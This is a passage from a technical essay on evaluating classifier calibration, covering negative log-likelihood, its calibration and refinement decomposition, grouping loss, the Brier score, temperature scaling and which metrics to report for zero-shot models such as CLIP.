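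- **Accuracy and mean confidence.** Their difference shows whether the model is over- or underconfident overall, and accuracy is needed to judge how large the noise bias is.
- **Any recalibration, and the labels used for it.** A temperature fitted on labelled examples of the task makes the result something other than zero-shot.
- **A reliability diagram with the number of answers in each bin.** Lane advises placing each point at the bin's mean confidence instead of its centre, and his own example adds error bars.

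## Negative log-likelihood and what it is made of

NLL scores each answer separately, so it needs no bins. If a test set has $n$ questions and the model gives the correct option of question $i$ a probability of $p_i$, then

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

The loss is 0 when the correct option has a probability of 1, 0.69 at 0.5, 2.30 at 0.1 and 4.61 at 0.01. For the photograph to which the model gave 88% dog, 12% wolf and under 1% cat, the loss is 0.13 if the animal is a dog, 2.13 if it is a wolf and 5.13 if it is a cat. These losses are 2 and 3 apart, like the logits (24, 22 and 19), because the logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus the same number for every option.

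Natural logarithms give NLL in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. One bit is 0.693 nats. The quantity $e^{-\mathrm{NLL}}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct options, so an NLL of 0.50 nats corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.61. For running text, researchers often report $e^{\mathrm{NLL}}$, called perplexity.

### The guessing baseline

A model that gives all $K$ options the same probability has an NLL of $\ln K$, whichever options are correct.

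| Test set | Options | NLL of a uniform guess (nats) | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 2 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| MMLU | 4 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| EuroSAT | 10 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| DTD | 47 | 3.85 | 5.55 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 6.91 | 9.97 |

An NLL of 1.2 is therefore poor on MMLU, where uniform guessing scores 1.39. The same NLL is much better on ImageNet, where it means the model typically assigns a probability of 30% to the correct class out of a thousand. A model can also score worse than uniform guessing, and a confident model with low accuracy often does.

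The user's list of options also affects the score. Suppose the user adds a fourth caption, "A photo of a fox", with a logit of 23. The loss on a photograph of a dog rises from 0.13 to 0.41, though neither the model nor the photograph has changed. Every added option raises the loss because it takes a share of the probability.

Dividing by $\ln K$ doesn't make scores comparable across label sets. If 95% of the images in a two-class set belong to one class, a model that gives that class a probability of 95% whatever the image has an NLL of 0.20, far below $\ln 2$. Some tasks are also harder than others with the same number of options. NLL is useful for comparing models on the same questions with the same options. In such a comparison, a difference of 0.1 means that the better model's typical probability for the correct answer is about 10% higher in relative terms, whatever $K$ is.

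### Why the true probabilities get the best score

Suppose that in some group of cases the options are correct with frequencies $q_1, \dots, q_K$, and a forecaster gives every case the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$. The expected NLL is

$$S(p,q) = -\sum_{k} q_k \ln p_k$$

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than $p = q$, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that proper rules encourage a forecaster to be careful and honest. Some natural-looking scores are not proper. Under a penalty equal to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who thinks rain is 70% likely does best by announcing 100%, which has an expected penalty of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for announcing 70%.

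To show that NLL is strictly proper, subtract the expected score of the true frequencies from that of the forecast:

$$S(p,q) - S(q,q) = \sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k} = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

This difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $p$ from $q$, the extra loss from forecasting $p$ when the frequencies are $q$. It can't be negative. For any positive $x$, $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Setting $x = p_k/q_k$ and summing over the options that sometimes occur gives

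$$-\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} \;\le\; \sum_k q_k\Big(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\Big) = \sum_k p_k - 1 \;\le\; 0$$

Equality requires $p_k = q_k$ for every option, so any other forecast has a strictly worse expected score.

The remaining term, $S(q,q) = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$, is the entropy of the frequencies, written $H(q)$. It is the loss of a forecaster who knows the frequencies exactly. It is zero when the same option is always correct and reaches $\ln K$ when all $K$ options are correct equally often.

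### Splitting NLL into calibration and refinement

The same subtraction, carried out separately for each forecast a model makes, splits NLL into two parts. Take all the cases that get the same list of probabilities $p$, and let $\pi_k$ be how often option $k$ is correct among them. Their average loss is $-\sum_k \pi_k \ln p_k$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k$ gives

$$-\sum_k \pi_k \ln p_k = \sum_k \pi_k \ln\frac{\pi_k}{p_k} \;-\; \sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) + H(\pi)$$

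Averaging over all the forecasts $f(X)$ gives the decomposition:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{NLL}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, f(X))\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration term is zero only if the outcome frequencies match every forecast. The refinement term depends on how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes. It is low if nearly all the cases given the same forecast have the same outcome, even if the stated probabilities are wrong.

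Allan Murphy derived an early version of this decomposition for the Brier score in 1973. DeGroot and Fienberg later covered the case of two outcomes, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) derived the decomposition for every strictly proper score and any number of outcomes. *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (Kull and Flach, 2015) split the refinement term further.

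The calibration term depends on the whole list of probabilities, so it can be large even when top-label ECE is zero. In the earlier example, photographs given 60% dog, 30% wolf and 10% cat show dogs 60% of the time and cats 40%. The calibration term is $0.4 \ln(0.4/0.1)$, or 0.55, and NLL is 1.23, which is worse than the 1.10 that a uniform guess among the three options would score.

A low NLL guarantees a low true ECE. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about KL divergence, implies that true ECE is at most the square root of half the calibration term. Since the calibration term can't exceed NLL, an NLL of 0.02 limits ECE to 0.10. This limit is too loose to help at the NLLs common on hard tasks, since an NLL of 0.5 allows an ECE of up to 0.50.

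### Two forecasters with the same accuracy

Two forecasters answer the same yes/no questions, and each is right 80% of the time. A gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. B gives 0.99 to half its answers, of which 98% are right, and 0.70 to the other half, of which 62% are right. (Assume that "yes" and "no" answers with the same confidence are equally accurate.)

| | Confidence | Right | NLL | Calibration | Refinement |
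|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all answers | 0.80 | 80% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| B, confident half | 0.99 | 98% | 0.102 | 0.004 | 0.098 |
| B, other half | 0.70 | 62% | 0.679 | 0.015 | 0.664 |
| B, all answers | – | 80% | 0.390 | 0.009 | 0.381 |

A has an ECE of zero and B has an ECE of 0.045, so A is better calibrated. But B's NLL is lower by 0.110 because its forecasts separate easy questions from hard ones. This lowers its refinement term by 0.119, and its miscalibration adds back only 0.009. Among B's confident answers, 2% are wrong, compared with about 20% in any half of A's answers.

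B's two gaps also show that NLL and ECE weight miscalibration differently. ECE weights the 8-point gap at 0.70 eight times as heavily as the 1-point gap at 0.99. NLL's calibration term weights it less than four times as heavily, because a gap of a given size produces a larger KL divergence when confidence is near 0 or 1. A 1-point overstatement at 0.99 means that the error rate is 2%, double the 1% that the confidence implies. At 0.70, the same overstatement would raise the error rate only from 30% to 31%, and its KL divergence would be about a sixteenth as large.

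Replacing every confidence in B's forecasts with 0.80 reproduces A's, but A's forecasts don't contain enough information to recover B's. Bröcker calls B "sufficient" for A and proves that B's refinement is therefore at least as good as A's under every strictly proper score. This guarantee doesn't extend to the total score. If B's confidence on its harder half were 0.95 instead of 0.70, its refinement would stay at 0.381 but its NLL would rise to 0.636, well above A's.

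Some papers instead divide the score into three parts: the loss of the best constant forecast, minus the improvement from telling cases apart, plus miscalibration. For B this gives 0.500 − 0.119 + 0.009. The middle term is called resolution or sharpness. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2024) note in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* that for NLL this term equals the mutual information between forecast and outcome.

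### What recalibration can remove

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) defines refinement and calibration more practically. If cases with the same forecast must all get the same replacement, the loss is lowest when each forecast is replaced with the observed frequencies $\pi$. Refinement is the loss that remains after this replacement, and calibration is the reduction in loss. For B, the replacement changes 0.99 to 0.98 and 0.70 to 0.62, which lowers NLL from 0.390 to 0.381.

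Nobody knows the best replacement for a real model, so Berta and colleagues suggest estimating refinement by the loss after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling fits only one number, which limits overfitting, but it can't always reach the best replacement. For B, the best temperature is about 1.28, which changes the confidences to 0.973 and 0.66 and gives an NLL of 0.383. The estimated calibration term is then 0.007 instead of 0.009, because one temperature can't fully correct both halves.

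Berta and colleagues used this estimate to track calibration and refinement as an image classifier was being trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The two were best at different times, so the version of the model with the lowest total loss was best on neither. Choosing the version with the lowest loss after temperature scaling, and then recalibrating it, gave lower final losses on image datasets and on most of the larger tabular ones. This is sound advice for people who have labels to recalibrate with, but zero-shot users usually have none, so the total NLL is the relevant figure for them.

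One part of the calibration term can be removed without labelled examples. If a model's average probability for a class differs from how common the class is, Kull and Flach show that multiplying each class's probability by a suitable weight and rescaling always lowers NLL. The method needs only the model's outputs and the true class frequencies. Someone sorting satellite images, for example, might know roughly how much of a region is forest. The guarantee fails if the class frequencies are wrong. In Kull and Flach's small worked example, the method lowered NLL by only 0.002 from 0.717, while adding a constant to each probability raised it to 0.732.

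### Grouping loss

Recalibration treats all cases with the same forecast alike, so it can't correct differences among them. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer. Calibration means that 60% of the group have cancer, but that could be everyone in one half and only 20% of the other half.

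Let $Q$ be the true probabilities given everything in the input, as opposed to $\pi$, which averages over all the inputs with the same forecast. Kull and Flach proved that refinement splits into

$$\mathbb{E}[H(\pi)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \pi)\big]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(Q)\big]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

If the two kinds of patient are equally common, the group's refinement term is 0.673. Of this, 0.423 is grouping loss, which a better model could remove by telling the two kinds apart. The other 0.250 is irreducible, because nothing in the data shows which of the patients with a 20% chance of cancer have it.

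On many benchmarks the irreducible part should be close to zero. A question about how many chromosomes a human cell contains has one correct answer, so that answer has a true probability of 1 and the others have 0. If the labels are right and each question determines its answer, the whole refinement term is grouping loss. It is then useful to know how much of that loss comes from groups that someone could identify.

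Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate the grouping loss. They take predictions with similar confidence and use a decision tree to divide them into regions, based on the network's internal representation of each input. If accuracy differs between regions by more than chance would explain, there is grouping loss. They fit the tree on one half of the data, measure accuracy on the other half, and then correct for sampling noise and binning. The result is a lower bound because cases within a region can still differ.

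They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions. Recalibration did not remove it. After recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. These kinds seemed to differ in how realistic the images were or in the type of rendition. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the method detected little or no grouping loss.

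A language experiment came closer to zero-shot use. BART, trained on five of ten topics from Yahoo Answers, judged whether a statement such as "This text is about Science & Mathematics" was true of a question from the site. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss on the five unseen topics, both before and after recalibration, but no evidence of it on the five familiar ones. Because the estimate is a lower bound, the familiar topics may still have grouping loss that it did not detect. Still, both experiments suggest that a single calibration figure leaves out more on unfamiliar data, which is where people use zero-shot models. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) also reports substantial grouping loss in large language models, including differences between questions about well-known and obscure subjects.

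### Large losses and wrong labels

The loss on an answer grows without bound as the probability of the correct option approaches zero, and a single probability of exactly zero makes the average NLL infinite. A softmax gives exactly zero only through rounding, but the loss on a wrong answer is always at least the gap between the top logit and the correct option's logit. A model with widely spread logits can therefore have a few very large losses. Even in B, a mild case, answers that are wrong at a confidence of 0.99 make up 1% of all answers but contribute 12% of the NLL.

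That can be useful when an error made with near certainty is very harmful, because ECE barely reflects such errors when they are rare. It becomes a problem when the label itself is wrong. Consider a four-option test with 2% of its labels wrong, and two models that always choose the truly correct answer. One gives that answer a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.9999, and both spread the rest evenly over the other three options.

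| Probability given to the true answer | NLL, correct labels | NLL, 2% wrong labels | Brier score, 2% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.124 | 0.040 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.206 | 0.040 |

The more confident model is better when the labels are correct. When 2% of the labels are wrong, its NLL is two-thirds higher, and nearly all of that comes from the mislabelled questions. NLL is still strictly proper here, but as a score for predicting the labels, which match the truth only 98% of the time. Differences in NLL between very accurate models may therefore reflect the labels more than the models, so the questions with the largest losses should be checked before interpreting those differences.

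Unlike ECE, NLL is a plain average of per-question losses, so its estimate is unbiased at any sample size and has no noise floor. For forecaster A, the standard error is 0.025 with 500 questions and 0.006 with 10,000. Rare huge losses make the estimate less stable, because a small test set may contain none of them or too many.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950, is the sum of squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome:

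$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p_{ik} - y_{ik}\big)^2$$

Here $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The score ranges from 0 to 2, though some authors halve it. It is strictly proper and splits the same way as NLL, with squared distance in place of KL divergence and $\sum_k \pi_k(1 - \pi_k)$ in place of entropy. A scores 0.320, and B scores 0.262, of which 0.0065 is miscalibration. This score, like NLL, ranks B ahead of A.

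NLL and the Brier score don't always rank models in the same order. Suppose two models each get 95% of a set of yes/no questions right. One assigns probability 0.999 to every answer it chooses, and the other assigns 0.80. The first has the better Brier score (0.100 against 0.140), but the second has the better NLL (0.292 against 0.346). Both scores are strictly proper, but this only guarantees that the true probabilities get the best expected score, and neither model reports those. Two strictly proper scores need not agree on how to rank imperfect forecasters (*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, 2020).

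The same paper highlights locality. A local score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, and the logarithmic score is the only strictly proper score with this property. The Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. With three options, a forecast of 50% for the correct one and 50% for one other has a Brier score of 0.500. A forecast of 48% for the correct option and 26% for each of the others scores 0.406, which is better because lower is better, even though it gives the correct option less probability. NLL ranks the first forecast higher. Whether locality is an advantage depends on the use, since a doctor may well care which wrong diagnosis got the other 50%.

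Popordanoska and colleagues consider KL divergence a more principled distance between probability distributions than squared error, which does not account for probabilities being bounded. Berta and colleagues note that the Brier score has the practical advantage of being less affected than NLL by sharp changes in calibration during training. The Brier score's upper limit is also an advantage when labels are noisy, but NLL is the better choice when the main concern is wrong predictions made with near certainty.

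### Estimating the calibration term

NLL is easy to compute, but its calibration term depends on the frequencies $\pi$, which are hard to estimate because with a thousand options practically every forecast is unique. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, show that in general no unbiased estimator exists for calibration terms of this kind. They offer an upper bound instead, the score minus the lowest possible entropy. That entropy is zero for NLL and the Brier score, so the bound equals the score. The bound is tight for very accurate models and loose on hard tasks. For A, the bound is 0.500, while the true calibration term is zero.

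Their more useful result is that a recalibration method leaves refinement unchanged if it never maps two different forecasts to the same one, so the whole change in NLL is a change in calibration. Temperature scaling meets this condition. When it lowers B's NLL by 0.007, the calibration term falls by exactly 0.007, and we know this without estimating the term itself. In experiments on image classifiers, the improvement measured by ECE and similar estimates depended on the size of the test set. With small sets, these estimates sometimes indicated that recalibration had made calibration worse. The improvement measured by the square root of the Brier score was stable at every size.

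The condition matters because a method that merges forecasts can improve calibration by discarding information. For example, replacing both of B's confidences with 0.80 removes all its miscalibration and keeps its accuracy, but also makes B the same as A and raises NLL from 0.390 to 0.500.

Popordanoska and colleagues estimate the calibration term directly. For each forecast they approximate $\pi$ by averaging the outcomes of cases with similar forecasts, giving more weight to closer ones, and then compute the KL divergence. The estimate's bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but the amount of computation grows with $n^2$. They used this estimate, computed one class at a time, to compare recalibration methods. On CIFAR-100, isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the probabilities, lowered the squared calibration error of all six networks but raised the KL error of five.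 Temperature scaling lowered both errors for all six. Whether a method "improves calibration" can therefore depend on the choice of calibration error.

Estimates from held-out recalibration, such as those of *V-ECE*, are too low on average. The shortfall is the remaining divergence between the recalibrated forecasts and the true frequencies, so a rough recalibration can miss much of a small calibration term. In tests on multiclass classifiers where the true error was known, the median V-ECE estimate recovered 72% of the absolute error but only 30% of the squared error. Estimating the absolute error requires only the direction of each gap, while estimating the squared error also requires its size. An earlier kernel estimator by Popordanoska and others was too high in 99% of the multiclass trials. The tests didn't include the KL error, but the formula for the shortfall also applies to it. The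 drop in NLL after held-out recalibration is therefore best read as a lower bound on how much miscalibration adds to NLL.

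## When the two measures disagree

A model can have almost no calibration error and still have a poor NLL. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Muthu Chidambaram and Rong Ge show this with a simple change to the outputs of a popular ImageNet classifier, a vision transformer. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 images. Then, on 40,000 other images, they set the confidence of every answer to that accuracy and split the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes. This left the answers, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. ECE fell from 9.42 percentage points to 0.18, but NLL more than doubled, from 0.65 to 1.45.

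For comparison, they used the same 10,000 images to fit three standard recalibration methods.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE (points) | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14% | 9.42 | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59 | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03% | 5.06 | infinite | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82% | 4.53 | infinite | 0.241 |
| Constant confidence | 85.14% | 0.18 | 1.447 | 0.275 |

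Constant confidence is the best method in the table by accuracy and ECE, but it is useless for selective prediction because every answer has the same confidence. Chidambaram and Ge repeated the test with three more ImageNet classifiers and with one classifier each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In all six tests, constant confidence had the lowest ECE and the worst Brier score.

The ECE is low because all the answers fall into one bin. The gap in that bin is the difference between the model's accuracy on the first 10,000 images and on the other 40,000. Chance alone would make that difference about 0.3 points on average.

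The rise in NLL comes mostly from the wrong answers. When the model is wrong, the correct class gets only an equal share of the leftover 15%, or about 0.015%, for a loss of 8.81. That is worse than the 6.91 of a uniform guess. Wrong answers contribute 1.31 of the total 1.45, and 1.03 of that comes from the equal split alone. If Chidambaram and Ge had instead kept the original ratios among the other 999 classes, NLL would have been lower than the original 0.65 as long as the correct class typically got more than about a fifth of the leftover probability. So a low NLL doesn't rule out uninformative confidence, particularly when the model is compared with a badly calibrated one.

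Histogram binning and isotonic regression have an infinite NLL because they give some classes a probability of exactly zero. Both methods correct one class at a time. With only about ten held-out images per class, the held-out images with a low probability of "wolf" often include no wolves. Histogram binning then sets that probability to zero, and a single test photograph of a wolf in that bin makes the average infinite. Setting a minimum probability would keep NLL finite, but the result would depend on the minimum, since one in a million caps each loss at 13.8 and one in a billion caps it at 20.7. The Brier score is more informative here, and it shows that both methods made the model worse. Correcting the classes separately can also change which class has the highest probability, which is why accuracy fell.

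### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them apart. Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the top answer and the accuracy stay the same. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that always keeps the top answer. They also show that it works without the logits, which many commercial providers don't release, because raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the same probabilities.

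The usual way to choose $T$ is to minimise NLL on held-out labelled examples. With $\beta = 1/T$, the slope of the average loss over $n$ examples is

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{NLL}}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{k} p_{ik}\,z_{ik} - z_{i,y_i}\Big)$$

where $y_i$ is the correct option for example $i$. The first term in the brackets is the average logit that the model's own probabilities predict for the correct option, and the second is the logit that the correct option actually has. The best temperature makes the two equal on average. NLL is convex in $\beta$, so a simple search finds the minimum.

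Suppose a model gives the logits 24, 22 and 19, in some order, to the three captions for each of 100 held-out photographs. The top-ranked caption is right for 71 photographs, the second for 22 and the third for 7. The correct caption's logit is therefore $0.22 \times 2 + 0.07 \times 5 = 0.79$ below the top logit on average. At $T = 1$ the model's probabilities imply an average gap of only 0.27, so the model is overconfident. At $T = 2$ they imply a gap of 0.79, which matches the observed average, so this temperature minimizes negative log-likelihood.

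| Temperature | Probabilities | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.6%, 11.8%, 0.6% | 0.923 | 0.166 |
| 2 | 69.0%, 25.4%, 5.7% | 0.767 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 58.7%, 30.2%, 11.1% | 0.795 | 0.123 |

Even here the two measures disagree slightly. A temperature of 1.86 would bring the confidence to exactly 71% and ECE to zero, but NLL would be 0.768, a little above its minimum, because the other two probabilities would fit less well.

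The method is simple but works well on real networks. Guo and colleagues, who popularized it in 2017, used it to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 points to 1.3. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that fits over 10,000 parameters instead of one, raised the ECE to 25.5 because 5,000 held-out images were too few to fit that many parameters.

Fitting even a single parameter, the temperature $T$, can overfit a small sample. If every held-out answer is right, NLL keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so fitting pushes the model's confidence in every answer toward 100%. A model with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of getting 20 held-out examples all right. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping $T$ at or above 1, so that the correction can't make the model more confident.

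### What one temperature cannot repair

Temperature scaling can't change a model's answers or remove grouping loss. It also can't correct a bias towards particular classes, as Berta and colleagues show in a simplified setting where each of two classes follows a bell-shaped distribution. The right temperature removes all the miscalibration of a linear model if the classes are equally common, but the correction also needs an added constant if one class is more common.

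Class bias of this kind can be large in zero-shot use. In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) tested whether GPT-2, a 2019 language model, could classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Without worked examples in the prompt, its error rate was 83% of the rate from always giving the more common label. They applied a correction that uses a temperature and also adds a constant to each class's log probability. The error rate fell to 31% of that baseline, and ECE fell from 20.0 points to 1.4. A temperature alone would not have changed any of the answers, so the error rate would have stayed the same.

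### A better NLL with a worse ECE

Because NLL measures refinement as well as calibration, an accurate model can be badly overconfident and still have a lower NLL than a better-calibrated but less accurate model. The old and modern networks that Guo and colleagues compared on CIFAR-100 are an example.

| | Error rate | ECE (points) | NLL | ECE after scaling | NLL after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
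| LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9% | 4.9 | 1.664 | 2.0 | 1.656 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 16.5 | 1.498 | 1.3 | 1.044 |

The ResNet has a lower NLL than LeNet even though its ECE is more than three times as high. If the ResNet is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is about 89%, so a user who trusted that figure would expect 11% of its answers to be wrong, but 28% are. Temperature scaling lowers its NLL by 0.45, compared with 0.01 for LeNet. Miscalibration therefore accounted for nearly a third of the ResNet's NLL, but its advantages in other respects outweighed that.

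The more accurate model doesn't always have the lower NLL. Ferrer and Ramos compared two other networks on the same dataset, VGG19 and a 20-layer ResNet. VGG19 made 16% fewer errors, but its NLL was 47% higher. Its ECE was also higher, at 19.7 points compared with 10.3 for the ResNet. After recalibration, their NLLs were almost equal.

Accuracy can also improve while NLL worsens during the training of a single network. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and found that late in training its test NLL got worse as its test error fell from 29% to 27%. They argue that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower its training loss further by becoming more confident, which makes it overconfident on new images. Berta and colleagues add that refinement can keep improving during this period, but a faster rise in calibration error hides the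 improvement.

This important 2017 finding doesn't hold for all accurate networks. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Matthias Minderer and colleagues found that several newer families of image models were both more accurate and better calibrated than the older ones.

### Taking accuracy out of NLL

How closely NLL follows accuracy depends on the models. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) studied many ways of combining the predictions of image classifiers in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*. The correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.86 before temperature scaling and above 0.95 after it, so differences in NLL between such models largely reflect differences in accuracy.

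Minderer and colleagues dealt with this by regression. Across the models they tested, they fitted a straight line that predicts a model's NLL from its classification error $x_i$, and then reported the residual:

$$r_i = \mathrm{NLL}_i - (\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i)$$

A negative residual means that a model's NLL is lower than expected from its accuracy. The model families compare with each other in much the same way on the residuals as on ECE, which is some evidence that the ECE results were not an artefact of binning.

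A single model's residual is harder to interpret. It depends on which other models are in the regression, so adding a few poor ones can improve it. It also mixes calibration with refinement, which can differ between models with the same accuracy.

Ashukha and colleagues instead advise comparing log-likelihoods only after giving each model its best temperature. Otherwise a model may rank lower only because of a general overconfidence that adjusting the temperature would fix. On ImageNet, they found that averaging a group of networks' predictions over several altered copies of each image made the log-likelihood worse at the default temperature but better at the best temperature. To avoid fitting and testing on the same labels, they split the test set in half at random, fitted the temperature on each half and scored the predictions on the other, then averaged the results over five splits.

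The advice suits researchers who want to know which model's probabilities contain more useful information. For zero-shot users without labels, NLL before scaling is still the relevant figure. The two figures can differ noticeably, as when scaling lowered the NLL of Chidambaram and Ge's vision transformer by 0.085, or 13%.

### Reading the two together

In this table, ECE is low or high compared with what a perfectly calibrated model would score on the same test. NLL is low or high compared with other models on the same questions, or with a baseline that always predicts each class with a probability equal to its overall frequency.

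| ECE | NLL | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The confidence is about right, and the probabilities separate cases well. |
| Low | High | The confidence is right on average but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, or the probabilities of the other options are poor. |
| High | Low | The model is accurate but over- or underconfident. A temperature may fix most of it. |
| High | High | The model is miscalibrated, uninformative or both. NLL after recalibration helps to tell which. |

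The pattern in the second row can also occur when one class is rare. Ferrer and Ramos tested a two-class speech system with a top-label ECE of 1.8 points. Its NLL was nearly twice that of the class-frequency baseline. Recalibration cut the NLL to less than 1% of the baseline, so almost all of it was due to miscalibration. An ECE of 1.8 points can be large compared with the frequency of a rare class.

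### Which numbers to report

Many papers report calibration error alongside accuracy. Both numbers are easy to understand, and reporting them separately lets readers weigh them for their own use. Minderer and colleagues did this in their main analysis and tested which number matters more when a user can abstain for a fixed penalty. In one pair of models, the first had an error rate 8 points lower and the second had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model incurred a lower total penalty at abstention rates up to 70%. The same was usually true in a more even pair, where one model led by 3 points on error rate and the other by 3 points on ECE. However, the constant-confidence experiment reveals a serious problem with reporting only these two numbers. The altered model matches the original on accuracy and beats it on ECE, but gives a user no way to decide when to abstain.

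Ferrer and Ramos argue for reporting a proper score alone. Their strongest argument is that if a user takes the model's probabilities at face value and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, the resulting average loss is itself a proper score. NLL averages such losses over a wide range of loss functions, so it can rank two models when one has better accuracy and the other has better ECE. They consider calibration error useful to developers, who can fix the model, but of no practical use to people who can't change it.

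One of Ferrer and Ramos's own examples shows why a user might still want more detail. On CIFAR-10, an uncalibrated network called RepVGG had a lower NLL than a recalibrated 20-layer ResNet and made 36% fewer errors. But when the user could abstain based on the network's confidence, for a tenth of the cost of an error, the two networks' costs were almost the same (0.309 and 0.311 of the cost of always abstaining). Recalibrating RepVGG lowered its cost to 0.239. Ferrer and Ramos agree that expected cost is a better guide than NLL when the costs are known.

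A single score can also fail to show how much of a model's loss recalibration could easily remove. In a sentiment test, GPT-2's NLL was 0.92 times the class-frequency baseline with no worked examples and 1.07 times with four, so the examples appeared to make the predictions worse. After recalibration, the ratio was 0.50 with no examples and 0.40 with four, so the prompt with examples was better.

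As a third option, Chidambaram and Ge recommend reporting a proper score together with its own calibration term. The two are in the same units, so readers can see how much of the loss is due to miscalibration. ECE can't serve as the calibration term because it averages absolute gaps, and no proper score of the kind they consider has a calibration term of that form. Reporting the total score also guards against methods that improve calibration by discarding information. Because the full calibration term is hard to estimate with many classes, they suggest computing it from only the top answer's confidence, and they prove that for NLL and the Brier score this gives a lower bound on the full term.

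They warn against computing the Brier score only on whether the top answer is right. A model that is always wrong on a 1,000-class test, with 0.2% confidence in each answer, would then get a nearly perfect score of 0.000004. Computed over all 1,000 classes, its score would be about 1.

Chidambaram and Ge's option seems the best of the three for comparing zero-shot models, because it includes the score that Ferrer and Ramos want and adds the part that recalibration might remove. The drop in NLL after held-out recalibration can stand in for the calibration term, and measuring it requires no labels beyond those already needed for NLL. Accuracy and ECE are still worth adding for readers who want to know how often the model is wrong and how far its stated confidence is off.

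## Where an image-text model's probabilities come from

CLIP learns to score how well a photograph matches a caption, and zero-shot classification turns these scores into class probabilities in a few steps. The probabilities depend on the photograph, the classes the user chooses, and how the user words them.

### From a photograph to probabilities

The similarity that Radford and colleagues use is the cosine similarity. If the image encoder turns the photograph into a vector $x$ and the text encoder turns the caption for class $k$ into a vector $y_k$, both of length one, this is $x \cdot y_k$, which lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying the similarities by a scale $s$, which CLIP learned in pretraining, and applying a softmax gives the probabilities:

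$$p_k = \frac{e^{s\,x \cdot y_k}}{\sum_j e^{s\,x \cdot y_j}}$$

The standard scale is 100, as Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) note in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*. Some papers give its reciprocal, 0.01, and call it the temperature.

Suppose a photograph has similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22 to the captions for dog, wolf and cat. The table shows the probabilities at two scales, before and after the user adds a coyote caption with a similarity of 0.275.

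| Caption | Similarity | Scale 100 | Scale 50 | Scale 100, coyote added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.28 | 0.950 | 0.786 | 0.603 |
| Coyote | 0.275 | – | – | 0.366 |
| Wolf | 0.25 | 0.047 | 0.175 | 0.030 |
| Cat | 0.22 | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.001 |

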